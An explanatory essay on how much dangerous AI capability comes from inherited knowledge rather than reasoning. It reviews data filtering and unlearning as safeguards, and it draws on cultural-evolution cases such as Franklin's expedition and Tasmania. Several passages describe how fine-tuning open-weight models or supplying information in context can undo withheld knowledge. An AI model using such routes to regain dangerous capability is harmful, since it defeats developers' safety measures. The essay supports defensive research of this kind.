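# How much dangerous AI capability comes from inherited knowledge rather than raw reasoning

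## What inherited knowledge and reasoning mean in an AI model

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing an enormous amount of it. Much of that text records what people have already found out, such as how a machine works, which experiment failed and what fixed it. Inherited knowledge is the facts, methods and skills that a model takes from others in this way. A model can also reason, which means using what it already has or can observe to work out an answer that nobody supplied. Most tasks draw on both, so when a model does something dangerous, such as helping a person plan a biological weapon, it is hard to tell from the result alone how much each contributed.

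The distinction between knowledge and reasoning matters because a developer can withhold knowledge. If a dangerous ability depends on particular knowledge, the developer could leave that knowledge out and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, call this aim capability shaping and give the example of a model that helps with biology research but not with making bioweapons. Fabien Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, expresses the hope that if the danger comes from models having memorized facts useful for bioweapons, removing those facts would remove it. But a model might rediscover the withheld knowledge by working it out for itself. In that case, withholding it adds little safety, and legitimate users still lose a useful source of information.

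### How a model gets its knowledge

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to improve later predictions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Facts end up in the weights without anyone entering them by hand, because they help with prediction. For example, a model that has stored the capital of France makes better predictions about sentences that mention it.

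In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city. No attribute could be inferred from any other, so the models could not find the answers by reasoning. The models first learned general patterns, such as how common each city was. Progress then stalled for a period almost proportional to the number of people. The models began to attach facts to individuals only after this stall.

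The test biographies used wordings that the model had not been trained on for that person, so a right answer showed that it had learned the fact rather than memorized a sentence. Zucchet and colleagues give the example that a model can learn that Paris is France's capital without memorizing any exact sentence that states it. A developer who wants to withhold a fact therefore achieves little by deleting one sentence if others convey the same fact.

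Pretraining passes on methods as well as facts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated which of 5 million pretraining documents most influenced two models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it occurred elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for those questions often showed a procedure, such as a formula or a piece of code for finding the slope of a line, and a document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others. So a model that works out a new slope is applying a method it inherited. The tasks were school mathematics and the models are now old,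 but the finding still complicates the definitions of inherited knowledge and reasoning, because a language model's reasoning starts from inherited methods, much as a student's does.

### How later training improves reasoning

After pretraining, developers train models further on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The usual name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave an early and detailed account of how it works. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A program scored each attempt, mainly on whether the final answer was right, and the training algorithm compared each score with the rest of the group:

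advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and each right attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. DeepSeek-AI supplied no worked solutions at this stage. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches.

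DeepSeek-AI started from a pretrained model, so the model already had inherited knowledge to draw on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much that start matters, using small models whose training text they fully controlled. They wrote arithmetic problems with the same logic but different story settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When pretraining included no simple examples from a given setting, or only 0.1%, later reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to that setting. With 1%, the skills transferred even on the longest problems.

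That result gives some support to withholding knowledge, because training in reasoning did need prior exposure. But the amount needed was tiny, and an imperfect filter could easily let that much through. The models had only 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and solved synthetic arithmetic problems, so we shouldn't apply the 1% figure itself to virology.

### What a model reads while it works

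A model can also use facts from its context that its weights do not hold. The context is the text available to the model during a task, such as the user's question, an attached document, or web search results. A closed-book question requires the model to recall a fact from its weights, while an open-book question provides the source in the context.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that the two draw on partly different machinery. They edited a model's weights to keep the components that many kinds of text share and remove those that serve only a few examples. They then compared scores before and after:

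| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edited model recalled fewer facts but could still use almost any fact in the text it was given. Its mathematics, however, declined more than its factual recall. In one problem about sheep, it set up every step correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Knowledge and reasoning are therefore only partly separable in the weights, and a skill that looks like reasoning may depend on something closer to a memorized table of sums.

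Some developers want to design models that separate knowledge from reasoning more fully. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that does well on mathematics tests without memorizing as broad a range of facts as larger models do, and proposes pairing such a reasoning core with a separate store of facts. A developer could then choose which facts to put in the store.

### Ways of withholding knowledge, and of putting it back

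Developers can limit a model's knowledge before or after training. Data filtering removes selected material from the training data before training starts. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge, or at least no longer shows it. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to adapt a model to a task, but other people can use it to restore knowledge the developer removed.

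That risk is greatest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests and close accounts, but it has no such control over a downloaded copy, which, as Bengio and colleagues point out, attackers can run offline. Much of the protection for open-weight models therefore depends on what the weights contain.

### Facts, methods and tacit knowledge

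Text conveys facts and methods better than tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A cookbook can state that bread flour has more protein than cake flour (a fact) and give the steps for making a loaf (a method), but a baker learns to feel when dough is ready by handling a lot of it.

The lines between knowledge and skill, and between tacit and written knowledge, are blurry. Roger observes that writing Python code looks like a skill but requires knowing the language's syntax and certain standard patterns, which a developer could in principle remove from a model just like facts. Some tacit knowledge also gets written down, for instance when scientists describe what went wrong in an experiment. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can already supply some tacit knowledge, citing o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that outperformed 94%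 of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The model only gave advice, so someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

"Dangerous capability" covers three things here, and they lean on these kinds of knowledge differently.

- **Help with biological weapons.** Part of this is information, but equipment, regulated materials and difficult physical procedures also stand in the way, so tacit knowledge counts for a good deal.
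- **Cyberattacks**, meaning malicious attempts to break into computer systems. The work happens on a computer, where a model can often try something and see at once whether it worked.
- **Breaking encryption.** Encryption turns information into a code that only someone with the right key can read, and breaking it means reading the information without the key. This is largely mathematics, and no training text contains an attack that nobody has yet found.

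A finding about one field may not hold for another. Withholding published virology from a model might badly limit its ability in that field, but a model trained without the published attacks on a cipher would still have all the mathematics people used to derive them.

### Why "how much" has no single answer

It would be convenient to say that, for example, 70% of a dangerous ability comes from knowledge and 30% from reasoning. Such a figure has no fixed meaning when each factor multiplies the effect of the other. Take an invented example, in which the numbers give a model's chance of success at some dangerous task:

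| | Without strong reasoning | With strong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the knowledge** | 0% | 5% |
| **With the knowledge** | 5% | 60% |

Adding knowledge first raises success from 0% to 5%, so knowledge contributes 5 points and reasoning the other 55. Adding knowledge after reasoning raises success from 5% to 60%, so knowledge contributes 55 points and reasoning 5. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them gives each factor 30 points, but a developer would not see a 30-point change, because removing knowledge from the full model lowers success by 55 points.

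Ordinary test scores mix knowledge and reasoning, so a single accuracy figure cannot show which one produced a right answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, treat recall and reasoning as ends of a continuum, based on how much a model must transform the information it starts from, and note that most tasks require both. Comparing a large model with a small one does not separate them either. Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found that larger models improve at both, but more at knowledge.

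Two narrower questions do have measurable answers.

Researchers can measure how far performance falls when a developer withholds knowledge but holds reasoning fixed. The cleanest test is to train two models in the same way, except that one never sees the chosen material, and check that they still match on unrelated subjects. In the invented example, performance falls by 55 percentage points, but the size of the fall depends on how well the models reason. If a stronger reasoner succeeded 40% of the time without the knowledge and 70% with it, the fall would be only 30 points. Researchers therefore have to measure again as models improve.

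The effort needed to restore performance can take the form of longer thinking, more documents, more fine-tuning or more experiments. A large fall in performance offers little protection if an afternoon of fine-tuning can reverse it, at least for an open-weight model. Rathi and Radford measured both the fall and the effort, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, and an unfiltered model could match the filtered models' grasp of medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

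In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) interrupted eight fairly small models partway through wrong solutions and added one of three things: a prompt to double-check, a relevant hint that did not give away the answer, or a hint from an unrelated problem. When none of the sampled attempts continuing from a point had reached the right answer, the relevant hint helped far more than the prompt to double-check, and the unrelated hint did little. Lee and colleagues call these points knowledge bottlenecks, and found more of them in science than in mathematics. Whether a point counts as a bottleneck depends on the model and the number of attempts. A model that fails in a handful of attempts might succeed in thousands, and a stronger model might not get stuck there at all.

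People who disagree about withholding knowledge expect different answers to the two questions. One view is that missing knowledge is a real limit, so even a model that reasons well would lose a lot of capability and regain it slowly, as human inventors would without the know-how of earlier generations. Another is that strong reasoning makes up for missing knowledge, so each better model loses less capability and regains it more easily. The third is that hands-on practice matters more than either, because much of what makes a dangerous project succeed comes from trying things, failing and adjusting.

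## What human history and experiments show about lone inventors

The best-developed argument that missing knowledge limits capability comes from anthropology. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich have argued for decades that humans owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, meaning know-how built up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. History offers some evidence on this, because accidents have repeatedly cut intelligent adults off from knowledge that their neighbours or grandparents had.

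### Why clever people still need to copy

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) try to explain how humans, who started out as tropical foragers, had spread to almost every habitat on land by 5,000 years ago with few local genetic changes. A common explanation is that humans are smarter than other animals and can improvise wherever they go. To examine this explanation, Boyd and colleagues ask readers to imagine being stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. They then describe what the local Inuit know about living there.

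Warm clothing requires caribou skins from the autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and boots need a special double stitch to be waterproof. There are no trees, so heat and light come from a soapstone lamp that burns seal fat through a moss wick. To get the fat, a hunter has to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, feel out the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler, and wait in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the seal disturbs a tuft of down. The only wood is driftwood, mostly spruce, which makes a weak bow, so Inuit bowyers strengthen it by lashing a web of sinew to the back. A newcomer who solved only one of these problems would still freeze or starve.

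Copying saves newcomers the work of solving problems themselves, but Boyd and colleagues point out that this saving alone would leave a population no better adapted. If copying takes much less effort than working things out, copiers do better while they are rare, because they mostly copy people who have examined the world for themselves, without having to do that work. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. When conditions change, more of them are left with habits that no longer work. Copying stops spreading only when this disadvantage cancels the saving, and by then the average person does exactly as well as in a population where nobody copies.

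Culture can raise that average only by improving what there is to copy. Boyd and colleagues use the bow to explain how. A small random change to a decent bow has about an even chance of improving it, while a large one will probably ruin it. A bowyer who learns from nobody can make small improvements all his life, but they are lost when he dies. If others copy his bow, the next bowyer starts from the improved version. Learners can also combine the thickness of one successful hunter's bow with the sinew pattern of another's, without knowing which feature made the difference. On this account, people still reason, but mostly about small changes to something that already works.

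Henrich developed the argument in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his favourite examples is manioc, a root crop that can poison people who prepare it carelessly. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* recounts that the people who process it often can't say what the individual steps are for.

### Burke, Wills and the nardoo

In August 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke led an expedition out of Melbourne to find a route across Australia to the Gulf of Carpentaria. William John Wills became his second-in-command. From a depot at Cooper Creek, deep in the interior, Burke and Wills went on to the Gulf with Charles Gray and John King. They took no Aboriginal guide for this stage. But according to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, an Aboriginal man named Dick saved two other members of the expedition from starvation.

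Gray died on the way back. The Dig Tree's *Surviving on Fish, Rats and Nardoo* describes how the other three reached the depot on 21 April 1861, exhausted and starving, and found that the supply party had left with only a few basic rations remaining there. They now depended on the Yandruwandha, the people who lived along the creek. Burke disliked relying on people he considered inferior and rudely refused gifts of food. But the men had seen the Yandruwandha make cakes from nardoo, a local fern, and they started gathering and preparing it themselves. When the Yandruwandha moved on, nardoo became the explorers' main food.

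Nardoo contains an enzyme, thiaminase, that deprives the body of vitamin B1. The men could eat until they were full and still grow weaker. Wills wrote in his diary that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant", apart from the weakness and the inability to move. He and Burke died within about a week of each other in mid-1861, probably of beriberi, the disease caused by a lack of B1. King went to look for the Yandruwandha, who cared for him until a rescue party arrived in September.

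Accounts differ on what the explorers missed. State Library Victoria says it was soaking the nardoo in water. Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* says that Yandruwandha processing only partly neutralised the enzyme and that a varied diet supplied the missing vitamins, while The Dig Tree's account stresses eating nardoo with protein. The three starving men had little chance of working out which part of the practice mattered by watching, since even people with modern biochemistry disagree about it.

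They also had almost no evidence to reason from. Someone who eats a bad berry and vomits an hour later can work out the cause. But nardoo filled the stomach and did its harm over weeks, the men already had many other reasons to feel weak, and nobody in 1861 knew that vitamins existed. The Yandruwandha didn't need to know about vitamins, because they had inherited a way of eating that worked.

The story is weaker evidence about the limits of human intelligence than it first looks, though. The men had about two months and were in terrible condition throughout, and Burke drove away the people who could have taught them. A healthy party with a few years' supplies might have found a safe way to live there. Handbook chapters such as *Cultural Evolution* (2015) also collect expeditions that ended in disaster, so they don't show how often stranded people coped.

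Boyd and colleagues rely more on Sir John Franklin's expedition, which set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and everyone on the expedition died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the same island in 1903 and learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. After two winters he sailed on with his crew alive.

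This is a better comparison because the place was the same and Franklin's men had more time than Burke's. But Franklin had 129 men to feed in a region that supported only small bands, while Amundsen had seven, including himself. Inherited knowledge probably explains much of the difference in outcome, though not all of it.

### Communities that forgot

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a more informative case than the explorers because they were living in a place they knew. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the group's older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors were left without kayaks, bows, or the leister, a three-pronged fishing spear. They could no longer hunt caribou, and they caught few Arctic char, though the fish were plentiful in their streams.

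The Polar Inuit remembered that these tools existed and what people used them for, so they had a large advantage over an original inventor. They still went without them for about 40 years, until migrants from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and showed them how to make the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. For a time they built kayaks in the wide Baffin style instead of the slim Greenland one, which suggests that they were copying the newcomers rather than reviving their own design.

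The Polar Inuit are an unusually clear case of failed rediscovery because they had decades to try, expert knowledge of the place and every reason to succeed. But they were a small group that had just lost many of its best toolmakers, so their failure is weaker evidence about what a large or well-supplied group could do.

### Henrich's model of Tasmania

Tasmanians appear to have lost far more, over a much longer time. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes.

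The Tasmanians' ancestors had owned some of the missing items. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, one for every 15 in layers 4,000 years old, and none from about 3,500 years ago onwards. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period. Henrich assumed that the Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else, and wanted to explain how a society could lose complex skills while improving simple ones.

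His model follows the average level of some skill, such as net-making, from one generation to the next.

1. There are N learners, and each tries to copy the most skilled person.
2. Most copies fall short. The most common result is a skill level α below the expert's. Results also vary, with a spread of β, so a few learners surpass the expert through luck or experiment. Henrich describes this variation with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose average lies 0.577β above its peak. The new generation's average is therefore the expert's level − α + 0.577β.
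3. The expert is better than the old average, and more so in a larger group, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptional. For this distribution the expected gap is β × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the group adds about 0.69β.
4. Adding the expert's lead to the result of copying gives the change in average skill:

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows if the expert's lead outweighs the losses in copying, and decays if it doesn't. Setting the change to zero gives the critical number of learners:

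N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

For a skill with α/β = 7, this is e^6.423, or about 620 people. For a harder skill with α/β = 9, it is e^8.423, or about 4,550. The table shows the change per generation in units of β at several group sizes.

| Learners | Simpler skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| 4,000 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 800 | +0.3 | −1.7 |

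Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. Leaving out children and assuming that men and women learned different crafts gives about 1,000 learners per craft, or 800 without the elderly. At that size the simpler skill still improves while the harder one decays, which matches the finer stone tools and the vanished bone ones. (Henrich describes the harder skill as still improving slowly at 4,000 learners. His formula puts that number just under the threshold, but the slip doesn't affect his argument.)

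The model explains why a society fails to keep an invention. It doesn't rule out that someone in Tasmania could have invented a fishing net. Henrich allows that gifted individuals may have reinvented lost skills repeatedly, but in a small population, too few people copied them well enough for the skills to last.

Henrich's model also leaves a large role for reasoning. A learner who can infer why each knot is there makes a better copy, which lowers α. If that halved α/β from 9 to 4.5, the critical number would drop from about 4,550 to about 50. Henrich holds intelligence constant because he is comparing human societies, so his results can't show that intelligence matters less than population size.

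### The dispute over population size

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that the Tasmanian toolkit was adequate for Tasmania. He argued that foragers make elaborate tools where food is risky to obtain, and simpler ones where it isn't or where they have to move often. In his reply, Henrich (2006) defended the model and clarified that "skill" had included knowledge as well as manual ability.

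Henrich's 2004 paper already contained his best answer to this kind of objection. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a colder maritime climate than the Tasmanians and ate much the same food, including seals, birds and shellfish. Yet they had bows, seal nets, barbed spears and bark canoes, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This makes it hard to argue that people on a cool coast have no use for such tools, although the two societies differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that population was the cause.

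Some of the archaeology is uncertain too. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which many archaeologists take to mean that people stopped fishing. Henrich reports another view, that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals and the Tasmanians may never have fished. He replies that never fishing on a rich coast would be as puzzling as giving it up.

Krist Vaesen and colleagues raised broader objections in 2016. They argued that models like Henrich's link population size to cultural complexity only under implausible conditions, such as everyone copying the best person, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence often doesn't show the link. Henrich, Boyd and others responded that the result doesn't depend on that one learning rule, and that the relevant population size is the number of people who learn from one another, not the number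 who live in a territory.

On the learning rule, Henrich has a good reply. If people copy the expert only a fraction p of the time and otherwise copy their parents, the equation becomes

change = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

so skill changes more slowly but the critical number stays the same. The reply about connections is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since archaeologists can't observe who learned from whom. Laboratory studies offer some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, cites experiments in which larger or partially connected groups accumulated more improvements. Still, groups of volunteers in a laboratory can't settle what happened in Tasmania over 8,000 years, and the effect of population size remains the most contested part of the case.

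### Toddlers and apes

If humans depend so heavily on what others know, they should be unusually good at learning from others from an early age. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but hadn't started school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

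| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

If the children had a general advantage in intelligence, they should have done better than the chimpanzees on both sets of tasks. On the physical tasks, the two groups only tied on average, and the chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick. The children did better on the three causality tasks that required a judgment before acting, so the groups differed in some kinds of reasoning despite their equal averages.

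The social tasks were harder for the apes than for the children because a human gave them, and even apes that have grown up around people must read the gestures of another species. A larger gap in the argument is that the experiment compared them with children of only one age. Toddlers who reason about objects like chimpanzees grow into adults who reason far better. Herrmann and colleagues attribute much of that growth to what children absorb from their culture, but a test at one age can't distinguish this from abilities that simply mature later. The experiment does support the claim that humans become exceptional at learning from others before they become exceptional at physical problems.

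### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues reported an experiment on whether a technology can improve without its makers understanding it better. They asked French university students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Two things determine the speed. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and a well-placed centre of mass gives it a better start.

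The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and all but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. On their final attempts, the first students averaged 123.6 metres an hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth students averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds, against a possible maximum of about 154. The researchers also showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 out of 10 and the fifth students 4.5, so by this measure average understanding did not improve as the wheels got faster.

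In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but this didn't make the wheels noticeably faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 got one that covered both principles, while 32 got one that covered a single principle. Those 32 tended to understand their principle better and the other one worse, apparently because they tried only arrangements that fit their theory. Inherited knowledge can therefore limit what people try, even though it can also save them time.

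The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was at fault. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team's account of its own replication, explains that each question offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. A student who assumed that the three answers were correct about equally often would choose it about a third of the time and lose those points. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues ran a partial replication with new tests that left the option out, reported in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). This time, understanding rose along with the speed of the wheel.

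A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues in Gothenburg, repeated the experiment with 90 people in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). Wheels again got faster down the chains. Speed was unrelated to scores on the paired-wheel test, but it was related to the quality of people's written theories, which improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the paired-wheel test measures the wrong thing, since participants practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them. That is a fair criticism of the original result, but every participant after the first also inherited the previous person's theory, so some of the improvement in theories may be copying.

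In Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*,

 the claim is more modest than the critics had taken it to be. The two say they never denied that reasoning plays a role in cumulative culture, only that a technology's improvement has to go hand in hand with its users' understanding. The original experiment gives some evidence for that claim. It doesn't show that understanding usually stays flat, and the later versions suggest that people who work with a device and its history often do learn something about how it works.

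### How far causal reasoning can go

Steven Pinker's 2010 paper "The cognitive niche" gives reasoning a much larger role. Pinker argues that humans use mental models of cause and effect to invent tools, traps and medicines suited to wherever they live, testing and adjusting them within a lifetime. He and his allies accept that people also learn from one another, which spreads the effort of each discovery. They disagree with Boyd and colleagues about how much a person can work out without relying on culture.

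Boyd and colleagues answer with customs that work even though the people who follow them can't explain them. In Fiji, for example, food taboos keep pregnant women from eating fish that are likely to contain toxins. The women share the taboos but give very different reasons for them. This shows that a useful practice can spread without a correct explanation. But a fish taboo is simpler than a kayak, so the example provides little evidence about how people design complex tools.

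In Boyd and colleagues' own account of the kayak keel, a hunter worked out what kind of device to try, but the version that worked was an accident. In the 1820s, hunters in West Greenland had guns but couldn't fire them from a kayak, because it veered off course as soon as they stopped paddling. A well-known hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind the boat, which failed. He then fixed a partly submerged board to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude boards below the waterline, where the boards steadied the kayak well enough to shoot from. Hunters refined the design over the next 50 years.

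Other evidence also suggests that people partly understand what they make, rather than copying blindly or designing entirely from first principles. A 2021 study by Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood found that bow makers among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, understood some of the mechanics of their bows but not all. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people with no experience planned and built workable baskets, partly by reasoning about what would hold together. It also notes that working out how a finished object was made becomes less plausible as its construction becomes harder to see.

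Osiurak and Reynaud, in *The elephant in the room*, treat such technical reasoning as the main source of technological progress. They argue that people can learn a good deal by studying an object and then experimenting alone. Derex and Boyd reply that laboratory objects are unusually simple, and that volunteers bring years of inherited knowledge with them. They add that even someone who could work out how to build a kayak from driftwood and sealskin would also need clothes and harpoons, and would run out of time and energy long before working out how to make everything.

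Understanding is most valuable when circumstances change. A potter who understands why a recipe works, rather than just knowing the steps, can adapt it when the usual clay runs out. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this point against Henrich's emphasis on copying. The point also fits Boyd and colleagues' own analysis, in which copying serves people worst when conditions have changed since someone last checked what works.

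The independent invention of farming and writing is perhaps the strongest historical evidence that people can rediscover ideas they didn't inherit. People in southwest Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes all took up farming without learning it from one another. Writing arose separately in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica, and almost certainly in China.

But the inventors were whole societies that had inherited a great deal of knowledge. Foragers who became farmers already knew which plants were edible, where they grew and when they ripened, and domesticating a crop took many generations. Farming also began late, only in the last 12,000 years or so, although Boyd and colleagues date behaviourally modern humans to at least 70,000 years ago. Richerson and Boyd have attributed part of the delay to the unstable climate of the last ice age, so failure to think of farming can't explain all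 of it. Even so, the record shows populations rediscovering things over centuries and has no example of one person doing it in a lifetime.

### What survives the dispute

Critics have mainly weakened the stronger versions of the thesis. The wheel experiments no longer support the idea that technology generally improves without understanding, and archaeologists still disagree about whether a shrinking pool of learners explains the Tasmanian case. Neither point gives much support to the idea that lone inventors can do without inherited knowledge. Osiurak and his colleagues dispute how people improve what they inherit, but their volunteers also built on the work of earlier participants. The Polar Inuit went without kayaks even though they knew what a kayak was and badly needed one, which is still difficult to explain if intelligence readily makes up for lost know-how.

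Franklin's officers were educated men with a library on board, but they lacked a small amount of local knowledge about clothing, seals and snow, and their general knowledge didn't make up for it. This is the part of the human evidence closest to withholding one subject from an otherwise broadly trained AI model.

How well this lesson applies to AI depends on why people failed. Some obstacles were human limitations. The explorers were cold, hungry and short of time, and an inventor's unfinished work was often lost when the inventor died. Someone without those limitations might have done better. Other obstacles were part of the problem itself. Eating nardoo gave misleading feedback, and no amount of thought would have revealed an enzyme that nobody had reason to suspect. A person in that position needs either the right experiment or help from someone who already knows the answer.

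Almost all of this evidence also comes from practical crafts, where a mistake may take weeks to show and a failed attempt uses up scarce materials. It is much less relevant to problems that a person can solve and check on paper. Srinivasa Ramanujan, working in India with little formal training and a few outdated textbooks, rediscovered a good deal of European mathematics before he wrote to Cambridge in 1913. He had inherited the basic methods and could check many of his results by calculation, while Burke and the Polar Inuit had nothing comparable.

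## The case that withholding knowledge limits a model

Franklin's officers starved in a place where the Netsilik had lived for centuries. Some AI safety researchers expect a capable model to fail in a similar way if a developer withholds the right knowledge from it. Their argument, joined to the anthropology that supports it, has five premises:

1. Individuals rediscover little. Other people worked out most of what anyone knows how to do.
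2. Models are in much the same position. They get most of their abilities from text in which people recorded what they had found out.
3. Some dangerous abilities depend on a particular body of knowledge, which a developer can withhold without making the model much less useful.
4. The model can't quickly rediscover that knowledge from what it still knows.
5. Nor can it easily get the knowledge from elsewhere, such as a web search or further training.

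If all five hold, a model without the knowledge will lack the capability for long enough that people can prepare better defences. That model, or a later one, may still gain the capability eventually.

The human record supports the first premise best. The third premise has some experimental support. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering reduced a model's harmful knowledge without otherwise degrading it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper from the research group EleutherAI, reports that removing about 10% of a model's training data did little harm to most test scores. The fifth premise often fails for a model with web access, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their context. That leaves the second and fourth premises, which concern how much a model can do beyond what it inherits.

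### Culture as training data

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope describes human history in a way that makes the second premise plausible. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which AI systems suddenly become far more capable in many fields at once. People who expect one often cite humans, who went from stone tools to rockets in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

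Pope explains the human jump by what happens to learning when the learner dies. In most species nearly all of it is lost, and only genes carry information forward. Humans pass some of it on through culture. He estimates the difference roughly:

- A brain that updates itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates, while genetic evolution takes a single step.
- If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns reaches the next, that still leaves the equivalent of about 120,000 updates.

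Pope therefore estimates that cultural change is roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The estimate depends on the assumption that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection, which nobody has measured. Many animals also learn from their parents, so the contrast between humans and other species is less sharp than the calculation implies.

Pope calls the human jump a "data-driven singularity", because individual brains may have changed little while the material available to learn from improved enormously. Each new AI model already trains on the accumulated written record, so AI systems would not get a second gain of the same size from acquiring a culture. Pope also sees no reason to expect a sudden jump in the range of things AI can do unless its training data expands to match.

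Pope's argument applies to withheld knowledge, though he wasn't writing about it. If a model's range comes from the range of its data, a gap in the data should leave a gap in what the model can do. Pope allows one way around this, which is for an AI system to collect new data itself, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments.

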